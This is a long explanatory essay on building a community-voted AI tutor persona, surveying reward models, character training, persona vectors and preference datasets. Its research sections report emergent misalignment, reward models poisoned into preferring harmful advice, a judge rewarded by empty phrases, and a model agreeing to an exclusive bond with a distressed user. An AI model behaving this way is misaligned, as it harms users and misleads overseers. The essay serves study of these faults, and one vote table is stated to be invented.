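In blockchains that use stake, participants put up money to vouch for transactions and can lose it if they approve an invalid one. Other participants can check whether a transaction was valid. Oh and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for training data, in which members back their submissions with stake and others can challenge them. That could work for a planted falsehood, but no one can check whether "Flint should be gentler" is valid in the same way, so a challenge could easily become a way to fine people for holding an unpopular opinion.

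The white paper doesn't explain how to count members who disagree with the community's "consensus". If 55% of members favor a position and 45% oppose it, Dobby's training would make the model defend the majority's view under any pressure. A reward model fitted to the votes would at least record the split, although strong optimization can then erase it. Members who lose a vote on open-source software can usually copy the code and change it, but Oh and colleagues treat a similar move as an attack. Anyone hosting the model would have to deposit money, which they would lose if they retrained the model with different values.

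### Dobby by late 2026

Sentient still exists, but Dobby has become less prominent. In February 2026, the Sentient Foundation launched as a nonprofit in Singapore and still named Dobby among the models that its sister organization, Sentient Labs, had built. A copy of the large model's page from March shows 87 downloads in the previous month. That is very few for a model with 660,000 owners, though it doesn't count people who used Dobby through hosting companies. When the Sentient Foundation (2026) announced $42 million in grants and investments for open-source AI in June, its list of Sentient's projects included an "OML family of models" (open, monetizable and loyal) but not Dobby by name. By November, the Sentient Foundation (2026) described itself as a developer of open-source tools and infrastructure and had hired a new head of product.

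Each SENT token now carries a vote, according to Blockworks' *Sentient Token Transparency Filing* (August 2026 copy), and holders can vote directly or delegate to elected representatives. The foundation guides decisions for now, and token holders are due to take full control in a later phase. Blockworks also notes that Sentient hasn't disclosed how the token holders' organization, the company and the foundation divide the intellectual property, or what formal powers the foundation has. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell what Dobby's owners own. Sentient doesn't seem to have published the result of any further vote on Dobby's values.

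The owners' claim to the model also depended on fingerprints. Sentient trains a model to give unusual answers to certain secret questions, so that the owners can recognize a copy by asking them. Tyagi had told Pandey that these fingerprints were hard to remove. In October 2026, Sentient (2026) announced that its researchers had tested ten fingerprinting methods and found that a sophisticated attacker could evade nearly all of them, including the company's own, while keeping the model useful. Oh and colleagues had already conceded that attempts to make a model's values survive retraining had had little success, so they relied on financial penalties. If the owners can't prove that a chatbot is a copy of Dobby, they have no grounds for penalizing the host who changed its values.

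## Reward models and constitutions for one named character

Sentient proposed using a language model to measure how far Dobby's replies departed from a written list of values. This works only if a model can tell whether a reply is true to a particular persona. Fictional role-play offers some evidence, because replies must suit a named character such as Harry Potter.

Ding and colleagues released RoleRMBench in December 2025 to test reward models on role-play. Each item has a character profile, a conversation and two possible final replies. A reward model gets the item right if it gives the higher score to the reply that human annotators preferred. The benchmark's seven parts cover storytelling, scene changes, role consistency, following instructions in character, safety, coherence over many turns, and attractiveness, meaning how well a reply holds the user's interest. For a persona like Flint,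 the study group's blunt history tutor, the most important part is role consistency, which covers whether a reply keeps the character's identity, tone and worldview even when the user tries to derail the character.

| Model | All seven parts | Role consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | 88.3% | 80.3% |
| InternLM2 20B, the best public reward model overall | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B, the best public reward model on role consistency | 70.4% | 70.4% |
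| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 64.2% | 60.6% |
| CharacterRM, an earlier role-play reward model | 61.1% | 56.3% |

Ding and colleagues trained RoleRM, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, on their annotators' rankings and public data. Overall, it beats the best public model by 18 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as a relative gain of "over 24%".

RoleRM is weakest on role consistency. The benchmark evidently has only 71 pairs for this category, since every score in that column corresponds to a whole or half number of pairs out of 71. RoleRM got 57 right and the best public model got 50. The margin of error on RoleRM's score is about nine percentage points, so its lead on role consistency is much less certain than its overall lead.

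RoleRM also had an advantage over the other models. Its training data and the benchmark came from separate portions of the same four role-play datasets, and annotators judged both by the same seven criteria. The other models had never been trained on labels made under those criteria. RoleRM's result is encouraging for a community that wants to train a reward model on its own rules, but it doesn't show that RoleRM itself could judge Flint. Ding and colleagues also didn't use RoleRM to train a policy, so their work doesn't show whether its scores stay reliable under optimization.

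### "I like this reply" and "Flint would say this"

Ding and colleagues' annotators read the character's profile first, then ranked the replies by overall impression. Their instructions were to put a reply last if it violated the character's established nature, to reward empathy, and, if all the replies were mediocre, to choose the one most likely to keep the conversation going. So a reply can rank high because it was in character, because it was pleasant, or because it invited an answer. This does little harm for most fictional characters, but Flint should sometimes tell a student to go away and rewrite her essay, and annotators following these instructions could easily rank that reply last even when it is the right one.

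*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) also distinguishes between getting a persona's facts right and behaving as the persona would. A reply could correctly mention that Flint teaches history and still sound nothing like Flint.

The wording of the question and the profile can change which reply members prefer. Of the first two replies about the Treaty of Versailles, A criticizes the thesis but praises one paragraph, and B curtly tells the student to start again. Suppose the founders ask three groups of 40 members about this pair.

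| Question | Profile shown | Votes, A to B | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply do you like more? | None | 30 to 10 | A ahead by 1.10 |
| Which reply would Flint give? | "Flint is blunt." | 16 to 24 | B ahead by 0.41 |
| Which reply would Flint give? | "Flint is blunt but fair, and says what to keep as well as what to cut." | 36 to 4 | A ahead by 2.20 |

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. With the short profile, the curt reply seems the most in character for Flint, but the longer profile rules it out. A reward model trained on the second row would make Flint ruder, even though every member had answered the question honestly.

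Without the profile, members would have to rely on their memory of Flint's recent replies. If the last update had made Flint too gentle, a gentle reply would then seem in character. Meta's annotators could see the traits highlighted when they checked its characters, which avoids this problem. But a profile can be so detailed that members stop reading the replies properly and only check for the required sentence of praise.

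The founders should ask both questions and train a separate reward model on each set of answers. They should give each member only one of the questions for any pair, since someone who has just said she likes a reply may be inclined to call it typical of Flint. If members prefer the flattering reply C but agree that Flint would give reply A, the founders will see that difference in the separate answers, but they would miss it in a single vote.

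### Language models as judges of fidelity

Developers often have a language model judge fidelity to a character, because human judgments are slow and expensive. According to *CPO* (2025), a paper on role-play training, scores for single replies are unstable. The same reply might get 0.8 one time and 0.7 or 0.9 another. Comparing replies with each other gave steadier results.

A judge that scores consistently can still reward the wrong thing. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when a language model supplies the reward, generic phrases that the judge favors get the same credit as phrases that belong to the character, and the effect builds up over training. Flint might learn to begin every reply with "I'll be blunt" and then say something bland. The founders can test for this by adding that phrase to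 50 evasive replies. If the scores go up, the judge is rewarding the claim of bluntness rather than blunt behavior.

Separate scores help locate such faults. *MOA* (2025) uses GPT-4o to give one score for basic conversation, one for consistency with the persona and its knowledge, and one for style. Flint's founders would need at least one more score, for whether the criticism is correct, because a model can imitate a stern tutor perfectly and still mark the wrong sentences.

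### Character training without raters

A developer can also train the persona from a constitution instead of the community's votes. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company did this for Claude 3, the first of its models to get "character training".

Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of traits as first-person statements, including one about not simply telling people what they want to hear. Claude then wrote messages that a user might send, each relevant to a trait. It wrote several replies to each message with the traits in view and ranked them by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a reward model on those rankings.

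One of Flint's traits might be "I tell students when an argument fails, and I tell them what would repair it." The model could write the message "My teacher loved this essay. Do you?", draft four replies, and rank the honest, useful one first.

Anthropic says the process needs no human feedback, but people still do much of the work, because researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behavior. Anthropic's post gives no measurements, so outsiders can't judge how well the method worked. The same model writes the messages and replies and ranks the replies, which is an obvious weakness. If it takes "fair" to mean "gentle", that mistake will affect the whole dataset, with no human raters to catch it.

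In principle, the method avoids confusing fidelity to the character with enjoyment, because the ranking question refers only to the character's traits. Anthropic says people found Claude 3 more engaging, but adds that being engaging isn't the same as having a good character, and that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a flaw.

### Eleven personas in the open

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of the method, with code, data and models. They trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones, on each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Their "flourishing" persona is the closest to Flint because it tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first. The training has three steps.

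1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. They also write several prompts for each statement, and a language model expands these into a longer list.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers the prompts with the constitution in view. The small model answers them without it. The first answer becomes the chosen reply and the second the rejected one, and DPO trains the small model on these pairs.
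3. The small model, now partly in character, writes about itself and talks to a copy of itself. This produces 10,000 reflections and 2,000 conversations, which become examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Unlike Anthropic, Maiya and colleagues don't train a reward model. In their preference pairs, the chosen replies all come from the teacher model, GLM, and the rejected ones from another model, so the small model may partly learn to write like GLM rather than like the persona. That can't explain the differences between the personas, though, since all 11 had the same teacher.

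To see how training had changed the models' personas, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. A judge model then guessed the choice from the reply. The researchers used about 25,000 of these choices to score roughly 150 traits. Before training, the three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, it was 0.87, so the same text had moved quite different models towards the same persona. The flourishing and loving personas were similar, but the flourishing one was less inclined to sycophancy.

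To test robustness, Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize which of the 11 personas had written a reply. They then gave the models eight different instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models given their persona only through a prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Fully trained models stayed in character best on average.

In a second test, the original, untrained model answered a question, and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, for identifying the persona in the second reply.

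| Model | Pairs from the teacher only | With the self-written examples too |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A judge model also rated the trained replies as more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. The Gemma result is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that training has little or no effect on general ability, except for a deliberately malicious persona, but their results are more mixed. With the flourishing persona, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%, well outside the margin of error. Its score on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose from 59.5% to 70.2%. The drop on TruthfulQA deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because this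 persona was built to tell hard truths.

No people rated these replies. GLM 4.5 Air served as both teacher and judge, which Maiya and colleagues acknowledge is circular. Telling a poetic reply from a sarcastic one is also much easier than telling a fair criticism from an unfair one. The experiments show that a page of text can give a small model a recognizable manner that survives some pressure. The founders would still have to ask members of a community whether they accept the result as their persona.

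### Narrow lessons and broad effects

Training a model on one kind of behavior can change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a language model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Such changes are a particular risk for a single persona, because a community's votes may all come from one activity, such as criticizing history essays.

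Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, looked for the same effect in reward models. They fine-tuned two strong public models from the Skywork series on 1,000 preference pairs from a single field, either medicine or finance. In every pair, the chosen reply gave plausible but harmful advice and the rejected reply gave sound advice. As a control, they also trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies were sound and the chosen one was more polite.

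The test pairs came from a different language model and covered eight fields, including law, careers, sport and relationships. These are the results for the Llama version.

| Measure | Before | Politer replies preferred | Harmful medical advice preferred | Harmful financial advice preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored harmful advice higher, eight fields | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Scored harmful reply higher, open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
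| Average lead of sound advice over harmful advice | 37.1 | 3.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |

The medical reward model preferred harmful advice 86% of the time in the seven fields it hadn't been trained on, and the financial one did so 97% of the time. The effect was much weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so the reward models had learned to prefer harmful advice beyond their training fields but had not learned a general preference for harm.

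An ordinary benchmark would barely have shown the problem. Both harmful versions lost only about five points on RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' general test, and still scored higher than the other Skywork model did before any tampering.

The control is more relevant to an honest community. Preferring politeness is harmless, but this training shrank sound advice's average lead over harmful advice by more than 90% and made the reward model score harmful advice higher in nearly one pair in ten. Puri and Prakash suggest that this may be because the politer replies were also vaguer and the harmful ones more reassuring. Flint's founders could do similar damage by fine-tuning a borrowed reward model on 3,000 votes about essays. Mixing in general preference data may protect against this. Ding and colleagues did so when training RoleRM, but their aim was to broaden the data, and they didn't test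 for this effect.

A small dataset seems to have such a large effect because of the last step of the scoring. The sign of a reply's score depends on the angle between the vector representing the reply and the final layer's weights. An angle below 90° gives a positive score, and an angle above 90° gives a negative one. Before fine-tuning, the average angle was 77.9° for sound advice and 92.8° for harmful advice, a difference of 14.9°. Training on politeness reduced the difference to 1.2°. Training on harmful advice reversed it, so that the average angle for harmful advice was 1.1° to 1.4° smaller than for sound advice.

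The gap between the reward model's scores for sound and bad advice narrowed before the ranking reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap had shrunk by about 70%, but the model still scored sound advice higher in over 90% of pairs. The founders could therefore keep a hundred fixed pairs of clearly good and clearly bad replies and track the score gap during training. A shrinking gap wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong, since it also appeared in the harmless control, and Puri and Prakash haven't shown that the gap must shrink before a reversal.

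### From reward model to policy

A damaged reward model does not necessarily lead to a damaged persona. Puri and Prakash trained ordinary language models on the same pairs. After DPO, Llama gave the harmful reply a higher likelihood per token than the other reply in 67% to 71% of test pairs, up from 25% before training, but none of its 800 answers to open-ended questions was misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning on the harmful replies produced misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time.

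Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The comparison is rough, because a reward model's score and a language model's likelihood are different measures, and likelihood also depends on how natural the wording is. Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy against one of the inverted reward models. They cite 2026 work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with a language model as grader caused broad misalignment in open models, more strongly than comparable supervised training did. That makes it plausible that preference training against an inverted reward model would misalign a policy, but it doesn't establish it.

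A community's votes are also more mixed than the experiment's 1,000 pairs, which all pointed in the same harmful direction. If Flint's members reward cruelty to newcomers in 30 pairs out of 3,000, the effect might be small or absent, and we can't tell from these experiments what proportion of such pairs would produce one.

Several papers explain the broad effects in terms of personas. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as the model learning a disposition that carries over between situations, while its abilities stay intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an account in which training on insecure code shifts the model towards malicious or sarcastic characters, because such code fits them better than it fits a competent assistant. It proposes that the training may also damage the model's ability to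 keep personas apart. If this is right, learning to sneer at weak essays could make Flint contemptuous in general, including towards a student who mentions that she isn't sleeping. The founders should test Flint on such messages even though nobody has voted on one.

### Persona vectors

Developers can also look for a trait inside the model. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, explains how they work. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one that calls for a trait such as sycophancy and one that suppresses it. The model under study answers under both. The researchers record its internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes at a chosen layer, and average them for each group. The persona vector is the difference:

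v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Suppose each activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the average was (3, 1) for Flint's flattering replies and (1, 2) for its candid ones. The vector is the difference, (2, −1). To make Flint less flattering, the developers subtract a multiple of this vector from the activations while Flint is writing. Subtracting half of it from an activation of (2, 2) gives (1, 2.5), which is closer to the candid average.

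The founders could also use the same vector to measure how far Flint's activations had moved in the flattering direction after each round of training on votes, before any member noticed. However, I would not treat the vector as a finished remedy, because in Maiya and colleagues' comparison, a judge found replies steered with vectors less coherent than replies from trained personas 78% to 94% of the time.

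Lambert also describes work by Lu and colleagues, who extracted vectors for more than 275 roles, from engineer to trickster. The biggest difference between the roles was how closely each resembled the model's default assistant. In long, emotional conversations, models drifted away from that default without any new training. In one simulated conversation, a distressed user asked on the sixteenth turn whether it could be just the two of them forever, and the model agreed. Lu and colleagues reduced such failures by capping this drift. Whenever the activations' resemblance to the assistant fell below a set level, they adjusted the activations just enough to restore that level.

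The lesson for Flint's founders is that a test of single replies can miss a fault that appears only after an hour of conversation. The cap itself may suit them less well because it pulls a model towards a generic assistant, which Flint isn't meant to be.

### A constitution for the limits, votes for the rest

Combining a constitution with a community's votes makes sense because the two have different weaknesses. The founders would write a few limits that no vote can override: Flint never praises a claim it knows to be false, never insults a student, and always gives a reason for its criticism. Members' votes would settle everything else, such as how long Flint's answers are, how dry its jokes are, and whether it starts with the good news. The limits could start as principles drawn from members' comments, as long as somebody then approves the text.

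With best-of-N, Flint writes several candidates, a language model discards any that break a limit, and the reward model trained on votes picks from the rest. This prevents popularity from outweighing a violation, as would the helpfulness threshold proposed for hearts at Meta.

The check will make mistakes, and they matter more when there are more candidates to choose from. Suppose 20% of Flint's candidate replies flatter the student, the reward model always scores those highest, and the check misses one in ten of them.

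| Candidates | Flattering reply sent, no check | Flattering reply sent, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 8% |
| 16 | 97% | 28% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 73% |

So the founders should also try to keep the reward model from rewarding flattery. Collecting votes only on pairs where both replies respect the limits would help, since members could then never vote for flattery. The founders would still need the check, because a reward model trained without examples of flattery may still score it highly.

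The evidence for combining a reward model with a constitution is indirect. Anthropic describes the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 as the final authority, with which any other training should be consistent, and it reserves a few "hard constraints" for the most serious cases. The combination uses the same order of precedence, but Anthropic also warns that Claude's replies might not always follow the constitution. Dobby's owners voted on its tone after its creed was already fixed, which is a crude version of the same design, but a single vote is little evidence of how well the design works.

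Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that training a model on a constitution slowed one of two kinds of rule-breaking that later training rewarded. It prevented neither, even when the later training also rewarded following the constitution. Votes from a study group would rarely oppose the constitution so directly, but the founders still shouldn't assume that limits taught at the start will survive months of training on votes. They should apply the check to the same replies that the votes reward.

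The founders also need to know when members disagree with a limit in the constitution. For perhaps one vote in twenty, they could show members a pair of replies in which one breaks a limit, and keep those votes out of the training data. If 70% of members prefer the forbidden reply, the founders can amend the limit or explain publicly why they are keeping it.

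## Who the raters are: PRISM, Community Alignment and models trained on one group

If 70% of members prefer a reply that breaks one of Flint's limits, the founders also need to know who those members are, how much the other 30% mind, and whether the members who didn't vote would agree. Most preference datasets can't help with this because they show which reply in each pair was preferred but include nothing about the person who chose it. PRISM and Community Alignment are open datasets that link votes to people.

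### Two datasets that link votes to people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The survey covered their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave, which they also described in their own words. Then 1,396 of them talked to language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial.

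In PRISM, up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants never saw the resulting scores, which ran from 1 to 100, so they couldn't anchor on earlier numbers. The top-rated model continued the conversation, writing two replies at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored replies. Participants also wrote an average of 29 words of feedback on each conversation as a whole.

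Developers can turn slider scores into preference pairs, but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider takes more thought to use and that, as with Flint's star ratings, one person's scores are hard to compare with another's.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that members' stated preferences for a persona will match their ratings. Participants said how much they valued qualities such as creativity and factuality, but their answers correlated only weakly with how they later rated their favorite replies on those qualities. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain the weak correlation. The result still fits the earlier worry that Flint's members might endorse bluntness in a survey but rate blunt replies lower.

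*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset that Meta released. Its 3,603 raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues report 233,319 comparisons in the version published at ICLR in 2026, up from almost 200,000 in the first version. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM and an early public dataset from Anthropic.

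| | Anthropic's early dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Links each choice to a rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Written feedback | None | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so developers can see how much people disagree about the same replies. They can't do this with PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts.

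Neither dataset is representative of the world's population. PRISM's participants all speak English and skew White, Western and educated. Community Alignment's raters came from a labeling platform, and only 2,215 of them are in the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

### Candidates that are too alike

Raters can only choose among the replies they see. To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, chosen to represent the populations of the five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, with four replies to each. The researchers had selected some of the replies to express contrasting values, such as traditional or religious values versus secular ones, and security versus self-expression.

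In every country, people's choices varied widely on both contrasts. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of them leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the participants' preferences fell within the models' range.

Developers usually get candidate replies by drawing several independently from a model. When the researchers drew sets of four this way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply, and 30% included one that emphasized security. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably make the values in the replies more varied.

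The same thing could happen with Flint's bluntness. If 5% of its drafts are really blunt, a set of four independent drafts includes a blunt one only 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4). About four sets in five therefore provide no evidence about whether members want bluntness, no matter how many of them vote.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, where having one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking one model to write all four replies at once and to make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a reply emphasizing security from 30% to 53%.

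The researchers also tested whether the extra variety helps training. They prepared three sets of candidate replies to PRISM's prompts: independent replies from one model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and varied replies from one model. GPT-4o then picked the replies that best fitted a particular value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on its picks. The models trained on varied replies expressed the value better than the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, compared with little more than half for those trained on independent replies, even when the replies came from 21 models.

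GPT-4o chose the training examples and graded the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from votes on varied replies, but not whether people would like the resulting model.

Flint's founders should vary the qualities they are unsure about and keep the rest fixed. They might ask for a gentle reply, a dry one, a blunt one and a very short one, all accurate. But replies written to order may not resemble Flint's normal replies, which could make the reward model less accurate on those. Zhang and colleagues used three varied replies and one ordinary reply from Llama for the first turn of each conversation, and a similar mixture would suit Flint.

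### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on one group's ratings behaves differently from one trained on another's. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. All the prompts were about gender, and the replies came from a model without safety filters, so some were offensive.

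About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases. The researchers counted any difference as disagreement, even between a four and a five, so raters with quite similar opinions can still disagree often. For example, if each rater gave a reply its most common rating 60% of the time, one point higher 20% of the time and one point lower 20% of the time, three raters would disagree on about 77% of replies.

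Some groups still differed systematically in their ratings. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they don't translate directly into points on the scale.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

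| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher with liberal raters |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher with White raters |
| Female and male raters | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower with female raters |

We shouldn't conclude that liberal or White raters produce better models. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original replies higher for emotional awareness, so they may define it differently. GPT-4o-mini scores replies by its own standard, so a model that had learned the conservatives' definition perfectly could still lose points. The researchers found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but this doesn't show that the experts' definition is right for every group.

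How the researchers processed the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. The next table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with no training.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Every rating, agree or disagree | 0.198 |
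| Majority rating for each reply | 0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Reducing the scale to two options made the results worse by 0.044, slightly more than the difference between female and male raters (0.034). Replacing the individual ratings with the majority's made them worse by 0.084.

Keeping every rating could help partly because it provides more data, since there were about three times as many ratings as replies. But averaging also leaves one label per reply, and it did almost as well as keeping everything. Majority voting probably did worse because it discards how far the minority disagreed. Using only unanimous ratings did worst, which isn't surprising since raters agreed on so few replies.

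These results apply only partly to Flint. Ali and colleagues trained the policy directly, without a reward model, so they didn't test how group differences affect best-of-N or reinforcement learning. Male and female raters could also be expected to disagree about gender, so the gaps may be smaller for comments on history essays.

### One score for a split community

A reward model combines everyone's votes into one score, even when the community is divided. Suppose 100 members of the study group compare two of Flint's comments on an essay:

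- Reply A: "You blame the treaty for everything except the weather. Add the Depression."
- Reply B: "You blame the treaty for too much. Add the Depression."

Sixty members find A slightly funnier. The other forty find it humiliating and strongly prefer B. If they used PRISM's slider, their scores might look like this.

| | The 60 members | The 40 members | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 70 | 20 | 50 |
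| Reply B | 60 | 80 | 68 |

Reply B has a much higher average score, but reply A wins a vote by 60 to 40, and the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward 0.41 higher. That small difference doesn't describe either group's opinion. Strong optimization would then hide the split. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) and both replies equally likely at the start, the optimal policy gives reply A 98% of the time.

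The vote can also come out the other way without anyone changing their mind, because people who barely care which reply they get may not choose consistently. If the 60 members pick A only 73% of the time and the other 40 always pick B, A gets about 44 votes and B's score is 0.25 higher. So the score can reflect how strongly people feel, but only indirectly, through how consistently they choose.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what the fitted score means in such cases. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average share of votes it gets against the other replies.

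This follows because predicted and actual wins match, as in the Versailles example. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the reply with more wins must have the higher score.

Ranking by Borda count can produce odd results. Suppose the developers add reply C, which is the same as B but with a wrong date. The 60 members rank the replies A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
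|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reply B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Reply C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Reply B now has the highest score, although 60% of members still prefer A to B. Adding a reply that everyone considers worse than B has changed the winner. Developers can therefore influence the result by choosing which replies to show, without altering any votes.

Members can influence the result by lying. If the 60 pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters generally have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. Hired raters have little reason to lie, but a faction that cares about a persona might.

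A majority's mild preference can also harm a minority. In an example from the paper, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' votes. Most customers are well off and vote against replies about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a few seconds but leaves poorer students without information they need.

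Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect such cases by training a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, perhaps the rater's identity, affects the judgment. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model identified replies on which the two goals conflicted. Favoring replies whose low-end scores were still acceptable made the reward model much less likely to prefer a harmful reply when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning one designed to get around safety training.

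For Flint, a wide range on reply A would be a reason for the founders to look at the joke before rewarding it, but it wouldn't show which members objected.

### Learning the raters instead of the preference

A reward model can learn about its raters from their prompts and choices, even when the data doesn't include their names. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this on PRISM and on the balanced English part of Community Alignment. They trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of raters. Each preference pair was included in 20 runs and left out of five. They then compared the probability the model gave to the rater's choice with and without the pair in its training data. A large difference means the model had memorized the pair and couldn't have predicted the choice from the other pairs.

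The reward models memorized easy pairs, where raters strongly preferred one reply. Ideally, they would have learned general rules and memorized only the hard exceptions. Widening the gap between the two replies' scores on an easy pair reduces the training loss but helps little on new pairs.

The models also learned patterns that came from how the researchers built each dataset. In PRISM, they associated high scores with the style of particular language models. In Community Alignment, they did much worse on unseen votes from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people joined in a second recruitment wave that aimed to include more people with less education. The less-educated raters didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in the subjects they discussed.

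Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized the recruitment wave. That is plausible, but education and recruitment overlap so closely that the analysis can't separate them. These raters may have had different preferences that the other raters' votes couldn't predict. The researchers also caution that their results are associations, and that the estimates are noisy because only five runs excluded each pair.

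Either explanation would matter to Flint's founders. If they invite 60 newcomers in October, they should test the reward model on votes from all 60 before training on any of those votes. They should do the same with votes on each new version of Flint, because the model may learn that the spring version's phrasing tends to win.

### Raters who change their minds

Even one person's votes may not be consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. When they had called a reply only "slightly better" the first time, they often didn't prefer it the second time. The researchers kept only the "much better" choices for their tests. Ten people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests the mild preferences of Flint's 60 joke-lovers may be the least reliable votes in the data.

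Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Raters may also interpret a question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean comforting. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference if each rater answers consistently.

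In an analysis of PRISM and another dataset, PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Filtering therefore matters, but the filtered result isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because people who answer consistently may differ from everyone else in other ways, such as holding more extreme views.

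Flint's founders could repeat one pair in twenty after a few weeks, with the replies in the opposite order, and add a "no preference" button. If a member's answers to the repeated pairs on a subject are close to random, her votes on that subject shouldn't count for much. Discarding all her votes would be unfair, since she may have a firm opinion about accuracy even if she has none about jokes.

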